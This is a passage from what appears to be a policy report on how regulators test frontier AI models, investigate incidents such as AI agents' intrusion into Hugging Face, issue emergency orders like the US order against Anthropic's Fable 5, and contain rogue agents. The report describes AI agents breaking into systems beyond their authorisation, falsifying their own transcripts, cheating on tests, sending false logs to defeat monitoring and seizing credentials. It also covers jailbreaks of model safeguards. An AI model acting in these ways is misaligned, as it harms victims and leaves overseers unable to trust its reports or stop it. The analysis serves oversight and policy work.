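It also sees 895 negative results, and in 40 of those cases the model has the ability:

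P(ability | negative) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.895 ≈ 4.5%

A positive result moves the regulator from 10% to 57%, while a negative one moves it only from 10% to 4.5%.

One checked success is supposed to settle a capability claim, but a positive score has not yet been checked, so at 57% the regulator is still well short of proof. If reviewers read the records and throw out the runs in which the model cheated, they might reduce the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5%. The probability that the capability is real after a positive result would then be about 93%. Reading the records takes only days, so it is often the best use of a regulator's time after a first positive result.

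Two negative tests would reduce the probability that the capability is real to about 1.9%, but only if the tests are independent. If the first test failed because of a clumsy prompt, a repeat will fail for the same reason, and the regulator will learn almost nothing from it. The regulator would do better to change the prompt, the tools or the testers.

The starting probability also matters a lot. If the model's predecessor nearly managed the task, the regulator might start at 50%. The same negative result would then lower the probability only to about 30%, and few people would call a model safe at that level.

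### Establishing what happened in an incident

Investigators of an incident mostly read records instead of running tests. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced the most detailed outside examination of the Hugging Face intrusion. Their analysis is 91 pages long (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face.

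Wijk and colleagues spent only six of those days at OpenAI. The company linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and agreed on the terms of the investigation on 29 July. The researchers visited for two days at the end of July, two in early August and two in mid-August, and published ten days after the last visit.

OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts for the first visit by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. The researchers pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a much broader one for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers substantially revised their analysis each time. A full set at the start might have saved about two weeks, although OpenAI was still investigating and may not have known what a full set would contain.

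Nobody could have read the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. The researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. For example, an early chart left out a large amount of data.

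The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the intrusion. The researchers found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They still think AI help was the only way to do the work in the time available, and given the amount of material, they are surely right. A regulator in the same position would also need AI help, though it could at least use a model from a different developer.

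The researchers also depended on OpenAI in ways that matter for a regulator:

- OpenAI set the period, formally 26 June to 13 July. Almost everything the researchers read dates from 7 to 13 July.
- They could request data but not search the company's systems themselves.
- They could not run the research model behind most of the intrusion, because OpenAI had shut it down.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

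The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how far the security breach extended, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company had investigated. This outside analysis therefore did not examine the warning signs in May, the decision on 27 June to let a test continue, or the later break-in at OpenAI itself.

The analysis can still be reliable within its limits. To check whether OpenAI had supplied enough transcripts, the researchers took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They took no payment, and they state that they disclosed in the text any removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. They also report that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the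 transcripts, and concede that they might have missed cleverer attempts.

They knew that a harshly worded report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by the substance. An investigator with compulsory powers wouldn't need another invitation and could choose its own dates and questions, but it would still rely on logs the company had kept.

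AISI worked much faster on an incident of its own. Between 25 and 28 July, agents it was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. These attempts failed and apparently caused no harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The technical report, which identified 19 instances across 122 test attempts, was public by 5 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it.

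AISI needed eight days at most, compared with the 37 days between OpenAI's discovery on 20 July and the outside analysis. AISI already had the logs, so it didn't have to negotiate for them. It also had far less to read, so owning the logs explains only part of the difference. AISI took much longer to examine why the agents had acted as they did, and published that work on 23 October, 87 days after the discovery.

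### When a finding goes out of date

AISI's finding about Cooling Tower held for about a month. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in mid-May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. A regulator that had written "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" into a decision in April would have been wrong in May and, because the model's name had not changed, might not have known there was a new version to test.

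Some findings are out of date by the time they are published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) covers a period that ended on 16 March, but it came out 64 days later, on 19 May. The biology trial measured models from the summer of 2025, and developers released newer ones before the paper appeared. Findings about safeguards can become outdated within days because a developer can change a filter without changing the model, as OpenAI did while AISI was still testing GPT-5.5.

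Testing is still useful because a later model will usually keep the abilities that testers found in an earlier one. Positive findings also give some warning about other developers' models. AISI found that the leading open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after AISI's first result for Mythos Preview, though less reliably. An official who read the April result had a rough idea of when anyone would be able to download a model with similar abilities.

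Tests of a predecessor also help set an upper limit on a new model's capabilities, though less reliably. METR set a limit this way for GPT-5.6 Sol when its own measurement failed, relying partly on the trend in capabilities. The method works if progress is steady. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A model released three months after its predecessor should handle tasks about 1.3 times as long under the first estimate and about 1.6 times as long under the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new pace.

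A limit like this is good enough when the predecessor was far from a dangerous level. If the previous model completed three steps out of 32, a regulator can reasonably give its successor only a quick check. But if it completed 28, even a small improvement could matter, so the regulator needs to run a new test. The limit is also weaker for an internal research model, which may have no similar predecessor that has been tested.

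A model's behaviour is a weaker guide to its successor than its abilities are. AISI found no clear relation between how capable a model is and how often it tries to cheat, and suspects that the details of training matter more. One model's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the next will stay within the limits of a test, and investigators would have to check this again for each new model. When testing abilities, they can start with the tasks that the old model almost completed and leave the ones it failed badly until later.

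## Emergency orders issued before the facts are settled

Even a quick test of a model can take days, and a regulator that fears a disaster may not want to wait. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order about a day after officials heard that researchers could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model. The order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers worldwide. The order lasted 18 days, and whether it averted any danger is still disputed.

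### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 uses the same model, its safeguards were important for preventing public misuse of these abilities.

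Within two days, researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's, were a concern. He was one of several "tech leaders" who raised concerns with officials that week, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (Arab News, 2026).

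On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by 10 p.m.

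Deciding and stopping together took little more than a day, and stopping took under five hours. The EU's ordinary procedure would take about 30 days even on optimistic assumptions.

Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some news accounts named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A government that had not already been considering export controls would probably have taken longer to act.

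### What the government said it feared

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not say what those services could do with the models or what evidence Commerce had.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, gave a fuller public account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that the government reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had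 no warning before Friday that the government considered Fable a national security threat.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was CAISI's job. It is therefore unclear whether anyone in government tested the Amazon technique before Lutnick signed the letter. CAISI could perhaps have reproduced one demonstration in a day, but it could hardly have learned how much further the technique went.

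The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Officials were probably also worried about who had access to it, and the argument over the Korean company supports this.

### Was it a jailbreak?

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before its release. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones, so it set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who got past the filters would then usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and says that Amazon's technique did not get beyond it.

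On the evening of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, and said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model it tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

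Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper and wrote, "It's not a jailbreak". *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports that she described the prompts as the kind of defensive work security staff need. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter, quoted in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, calls models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Stamos also said that Fable 5, unlike the Mythos models, could not turn what it found into a fully autonomous attack, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

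The dispute is partly about wording. Amazon's researchers did get around a safeguard, and Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass and trained a new filter to stop it. Moussouris argues that the output was useful to defenders and no great help to attackers.

More importantly, the public evidence suggests that the bypass didn't give anyone a dangerous capability they couldn't get elsewhere. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had lost its product and which gave Moussouris the paper. But others could easily repeat the comparison, since they could use the other models too. The government's public reply was Sacks's description, with no test results.

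Officials may have worried more broadly that a small flaw in the safeguards meant there were larger ones. That fear was reasonable given how capable the model was, and nobody could have ruled it out on a Friday afternoon. Commerce showed that a government can have a frontier model stopped in about a day, though it did not establish that stopping this one was necessary.

### The "is-informed" letter

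Commerce normally makes export rules through a public process, with notice and time for comments. It could move so fast here because it used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

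The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Kessler confirmed that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. Skipping the review saved time, but it also removed a chance for someone outside Commerce to ask for the evidence.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Commerce used these powers to restrict foreign nationals of every country, a step for which Mayer Brown finds no precedent.

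It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but Fable users receive only the model's answers, not its weights. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power. Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that argument and finds the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein, however, thinks the legal framework is at least plausible on its face.

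Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, leaving a court little time to rule on it.

The order worked quickly because Anthropic obeyed at once. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Another developer might have kept its model running and asked a judge to suspend the order, and the government would have had to defend a weak legal case before the model was stopped.

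### What changed before the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic House members sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked which tests the order was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted.

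On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The letter said the talks had produced "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

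By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it undermines the case for the order, since the old safeguards were in place on 12 June. Lutnick wrote only that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Commerce published no criteria for lifting the order, so outsiders can't tell whether it did so because of the filter or the promises.

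Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It scores how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. A scale like this could help a regulator decide within hours whether a claim is an emergency. But Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have their own models to sell, so a regulator would need to be able to change the scoring.

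### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of trusted partners. The government had requested this limited release, and OpenAI shared the partners' names with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

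Delaying a release does less damage than withdrawing a model, because nobody has built anything on the new model yet. It also gives testers time while the developer still controls access. But OpenAI received only a request, and as far as anyone knows the government published no finding about GPT-5.6, so outsiders had even less to examine than in Anthropic's case.

A limit on release also doesn't restrict a developer's internal use. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an internal test. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes the related criticism that restrictions just before release do not control or slow development.

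In early August, the administration reportedly settled its voluntary framework for future releases, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### Interim measures in the EU

The EU has had a comparable emergency power since 10 August. Under Article 5(3) of Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can order interim measures against a provider before it opens formal proceedings, and these can include keeping a model off the market. It has to meet three conditions:

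- The matter is urgent.
- The urgency comes from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.
- There is a prima facie infringement of the Act, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken it.

The article does not require the Commission to evaluate the model first and, unlike the procedure for fines, it sets no minimum period for the provider to respond. In principle, the Commission could act about as quickly as Commerce did. By early December it had not announced any such order.

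The Fable case would probably have failed the third condition, because a jailbreak isn't in itself a breach of the Act. The Commission would have had to show that Anthropic appeared to have neglected a duty, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, which would have been difficult given the thousands of hours of testing before release. This requirement protects careful developers from sudden orders, but it may also prevent the Commission from using Article 5(3) against a model that turns out to be dangerous even though its provider complied with the law.

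The condition also limits what the Commission can do about internal models. If the exemption for research and testing covers such a model, its provider has probably not infringed the Act by testing it, and the Commission has no basis for interim measures.

Article 5(3) sets no time limit on an order, and its legal basis may be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. A provider could argue that a power to block a model is more than a detailed arrangement. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it ask for a model's withdrawal, and that interim measures only bring this forward.

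### When acting first makes sense

A regulator can be right to act on a claim that is probably false. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. An order does unnecessary damage only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Leaving the model alone costs p × M on average. Acting is therefore better than not acting when

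p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real danger would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the regulator should act whenever the probability that the danger is real is above 10%. This is the best argument for early action, and officials could use it to defend the June order even if they had doubts about the jailbreak.

The regulator can also test first. The model stays available during the test, so the expected harm from waiting is p × D, where D is the harm expected during the test if the danger is real. If the test is reliable, testing first is better than an immediate order when p is below F / (F + D). D is usually smaller than M, so a regulator that can test needs a higher p to justify acting at once than one that can't.

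Suppose somebody claims a new model can break into banks' payment systems. (All the numbers are invented.) An order would last 20 days, long enough for the developer to fix the problem, and would cost users $10 million a day, for a total cost, F, of $200 million. If the claim is true and nobody acts, the attacks will cost $1.8 billion. A test takes four days, during which attacks would do $300 million of damage if the claim is true. The regulator could also restrict the model for the four days of testing, then lift the order if the test finds nothing.

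| Option | Expected cost if p = 20% | Expected cost if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | $360 million | $90 million |
| Order for 20 days | $160 million | $190 million |
| Test first, model still available | $60 million | $15 million |
| Order for 4 days while testing | $32 million | $38 million |

The regulator should restrict the model while testing it if p is 20%, but test first if p is 5%. The two options are equally good when p is about 12%. The 20-day order is never the best option in this example, although at 20% it is much better than doing nothing.

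That result depends on a good test. If the test misses 40% of real dangers, then at p = 20% the regulator has an 8% chance of clearing a dangerous model. The expected cost rises to $180 million for testing first and $176 million for the four-day order. The 20-day order still costs $160 million, which now makes it the cheapest option. Poor testing methods are therefore a reason for longer orders.

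M should include only the harm that an order would prevent. If attackers can do the same thing with another public model, withdrawing this one prevents very little. With M at $200 million instead of $1.8 billion, the regulator would need to be more than 50% sure for an order to be better than doing nothing. Much of the argument between Sacks and Anthropic was about M. Sacks described a weapon that Fable had made available, while Anthropic described something people could already get from GPT-5.5.

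Waiting for a quick test would probably have done little harm in June. Anthropic could switch Fable off at any time, unlike a developer that has published its weights. It also kept customers' data for 30 days, so investigators could have looked for signs that someone was already misusing the technique. Anthropic had made a first comparison with other models by Friday evening, although its full review of the evidence took about two weeks. Based on the public evidence, a quick test would have been better than the order Commerce issued, unless officials had intelligence that a foreign service was about to use the model.

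### Objections and possible safeguards

The calculation assumes that the regulator is honest and knows roughly what an order will cost, and critics of the June order doubt both.

The first worry is that regulators will act on a mistaken claim. Bessent heard the claim from the head of a company that has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also competes with it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that one company's report set off the shutdown without independent validation or a public record. Rasser proposes a new agency that could start a 72-hour emergency review when a threat is credible and acute, and then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent validation and published its written reasons within 30 days.

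Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even though developers spend months probing their own models, because the reviewers would only be checking one specific claim against results they already hold from tests before release. That would have been enough time to compare Fable with GPT-5.5, but not to find out whether the safeguards had larger holes. The temporary order is meant to cover that longer period.

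Rasser would build the agency on CAISI, whose leaders the Commerce Secretary can dismiss at will. Had the agency existed in June, those leaders would have had to review an order the Secretary had signed, so Rasser wants fixed terms and protected funding in place first.

The second objection is that emergency orders can be misused for political ends. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner asked whether the government was acting on "objective national security concerns or something else". The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials were worried about more than one company, but OpenAI didn't face a 90-minute deadline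 or a threat of prosecution. The known facts are consistent with either a security motive or a political one. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* also leaves open whether the order reflected a legitimate concern or a disproportionate response.

It would help if governments published their reasons for emergency orders. A government has to keep the details of a working jailbreak secret, but it can publish which models it compared and what each could do. Everybody could then see if a rival's model did just as well and stayed on sale. In May, before these events, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a White House without an orderly process would improvise under pressure, and called that "a recipe for overreach".

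An order can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Security teams use these models to find flaws before attackers do, so Moussouris asked for their access to be restored. The EU had been offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and lost access within days. Even Anthropic's foreign researchers were barred, though Rozenshtein points out that they might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* adds that, in the longer term, strict US controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers.

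Giving an order a short expiry or a narrower scope limits all of these harms. On 26 June, Commerce exempted approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos restrictions, and it isn't obvious why it couldn't have done so on 12 June. Rasser's agency would have remedies ranging from a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat.

When a short order is about to expire, the regulator may clear a model on the basis of a poor test or keep renewing the order. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would address the repeated renewals but make the regulator more likely to rely on a poor test to clear the model.

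The hardest objection to answer is that emergency orders may discourage disclosure. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might keep more models in-house and become less willing to talk to the government about vulnerabilities, Ma reports. Anthropic had been unusually open about what Mythos could do and had given officials early access. It then lost its two best models for more than two weeks. It has since promised to share more, but a company under an export order has little choice, and other developers may have concluded that they should share less.

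Predictable remedies should help somewhat. A developer that expects an order to fix a filter has less reason to hide a jailbreak than one that expects to lose the product. Nobody has tried this with frontier models yet. If Murphy is right, emergency orders will help regulators respond faster to the dangers they hear about, but will also make them less likely to hear about later ones.

| | US letter of 12 June | EU interim measures | Rasser's proposal |
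|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for acting | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Urgency, risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement | Credible, acute threat |
| Testing before the order | None required | None required | 72-hour review |
| Expiry | "Until further notice" | None stated | Lapses if deadlines pass |
| Independent validation | None required | None required | Within 30 days |

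## Containing an incident in progress

Commerce's June order stopped two models within hours because Anthropic switched them off. Officials could not have done this themselves, and the same would be true in almost any AI incident, because developers, cloud companies, data centre operators and victims control the systems involved. A regulator can issue orders, warn others and help coordinate the response, but it first has to know which company to call.

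### Who can stop an agent

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways to stop an out-of-control AI system, ending with the least targeted and most costly. The table adapts this ranking and adds steps a victim can take.

| Action | Who can take it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's run | Developer, or the business running the agent | Other copies keep running |
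| Revoke credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Victim, developer or cloud company | The agent holds others that nobody knows about |
| Isolate the systems under attack | Victim | The agent moves on to another target |
| Suspend a customer or withdraw a hosted model | Developer, or the cloud company serving the model | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the servers | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it |
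| Disconnect the servers from the internet | Network companies, data centre operator | One missed connection is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or grid operator | Backup power keeps the servers running |

Ending the run is usually the best option because it stops the agent everywhere at once without disrupting anyone else. But even a cooperative developer can miss something. OpenAI began stopping its test runs on 19 July and found one more version of the research model ten days later.

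The measures further down the table affect more people. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that most kinds of intervention can be narrow or broad. A network company can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Disconnecting the building would also cut off every other customer with servers there.

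Cutting the power is a poor last resort for stopping a runaway AI system. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it quickly. A power cut also might not stop the system, since data centres in two recent events kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. If the companies involved refuse to act, officials would realistically have to seek a shutdown through the courts. Officials might ignore legal obstacles in an obvious national catastrophe, so the lack of quick legal authority matters most for a moderately dangerous system running in a known place.

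Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, trains it further for hacking and runs it as an agent on rented servers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself until nobody has a full list. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing. The model's original developer has no control over the agent or the servers, so an order like the one Commerce sent to Anthropic would go to the wrong company.

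### What a regulator can add

According to Feldgoise and colleagues, officials who want to order a shutdown may first need to know:

- where the incident comes from
- which measure would stop it with the least disruption
- who controls that measure and how to reach them
- how to check that it has worked

In July, nobody could answer the first of these until nine days after the breach of Hugging Face.

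A regulator is more useful when an agent has reached several companies. Each victim can protect only its own systems and may not know of the others. A regulator that hears from all of them can compare their evidence, look for the source and warn organisations that the agent hasn't reached. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate an emergency response.

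US lawmakers have focused on the power to give orders. A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. In November, California's governor released recommendations that would give the state a similar power, as Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports.

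The federal bill would also require the most powerful models to have a working kill switch, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, and California's plan includes verified containment procedures. Colgan and colleagues are therefore a little unfair to both when they object that current proposals deal with who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to stop it. However, a kill switch at the developer would not have helped with the agent on rented servers.

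### The argument that slow institutions will fail

The argument has five premises:

1. An AI agent can finish doing serious harm within hours.
2. The first evidence looks like an ordinary cyberattack or outage.
3. The developer may not know that its model is responsible.
4. Authority is split between agencies and countries.
5. Some of the harm cannot be undone.

If all of this is true, an authority that takes weeks will arrive after the damage is done.

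Some agents work that fast. In July, agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in under 13 hours. Chatbots can also do harm quickly when many people misuse them at once. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. At that rate, it would produce around 160,000 in a day. Other incidents are much slower. OpenAI's agents used the German wiki for two months, which would have left time for an investigation if somebody had reported it at the start.

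The claim about first evidence is weaker. By the time Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it had worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible. A victim that mistakes an agent for a human hacker will also still do most of the right things, such as cancelling passwords and isolating servers. The mistake matters more for stopping the attack at its source, because nobody will ask AI companies to check what their agents are doing. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* therefore proposes criteria for raising an international alert when AI involvement is credibly suspected but not yet proven.

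There is much better evidence that developers may not know an incident is under way. OpenAI needed more than eight days to notice what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and up to 55 days to notice the Medicare breach. The UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers by its own agents within three days, but those agents were running in tests that it supervised. A developer that has licensed its model to another business may see nothing of what the model does there.

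Authority to intervene is split almost everywhere. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU's division of enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention, because it is often unclear who is responsible for an agent. They add that regulators who check on companies only intermittently are badly placed to intervene in what agents are doing. International coordination on AI is harder still. Chatham House (2026) calls it "close to impossible" at present and advises governments to prepare for a crisis that might make it possible.

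A single authority can still move fast when it deals with only one company, as Commerce did in June. International bodies may sometimes be able to act without a new agreement. Chatham House suggests, for example, that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four layers: containing the incident, regaining control, restoring the technical systems and restoring society to its earlier state. Hugging Face managed the first three within days, but it could not undo the agents' copying of source code. The copying doesn't seem to have led to grave harm, but a leaked method for making a weapon could, and that leak could not be undone either.

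#### The missing premise

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Private companies hold the controls, so an incident can end quickly even if an authority is slow. The argument needs a sixth premise, that those companies will fail to use them in time.

Colgan and colleagues describe four ways a developer could fail to contain an incident. The developer may be unwilling to act because of commercial or legal worries, or it may be unable to. The agent may have taken over the developer's credentials and monitoring. Or people may not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. A capable system could cause any of these by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge, so several could easily happen together.

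This makes a large difference to the odds. Suppose five controls could each stop an agent and each has a 20% chance of failing (the numbers are invented). If the failures are independent, all five fail about once in 3,000 incidents:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

If there is also a 2% chance that the agent has taken over the accounts and logs on which all five controls depend, the chance of total failure rises more than 60-fold, to about 2%. A sixth control that depends on the same accounts would hardly help, but one that works without them, such as a person at the data centre who can disconnect the right servers, could help a great deal.

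Public authorities could be a backup of this kind if they had their own information and their own way to reach the data centre. An agent that fools the developer will also fool authorities who learn about incidents only from the developer's logs.

### How long an order stays useful

Whether an order comes too late to be useful depends mainly on who has copies of the model.

| | After a day | After a week | After a month |
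|---|---|---|---|
| Customers misuse a hosted model | Works | Works against further misuse | Mostly works, though attackers may have switched models |
| An internal model acts outside its developer's control | Works if somebody knows the source and the agents run only on the developer's computers | Works on the same conditions, if the runs are still going | Usually affects only the next test |
| An open-weight model turns out to be dangerous after release | Slows new downloads | Can restrict large hosting companies, but not existing copies | Does little except for the next model |

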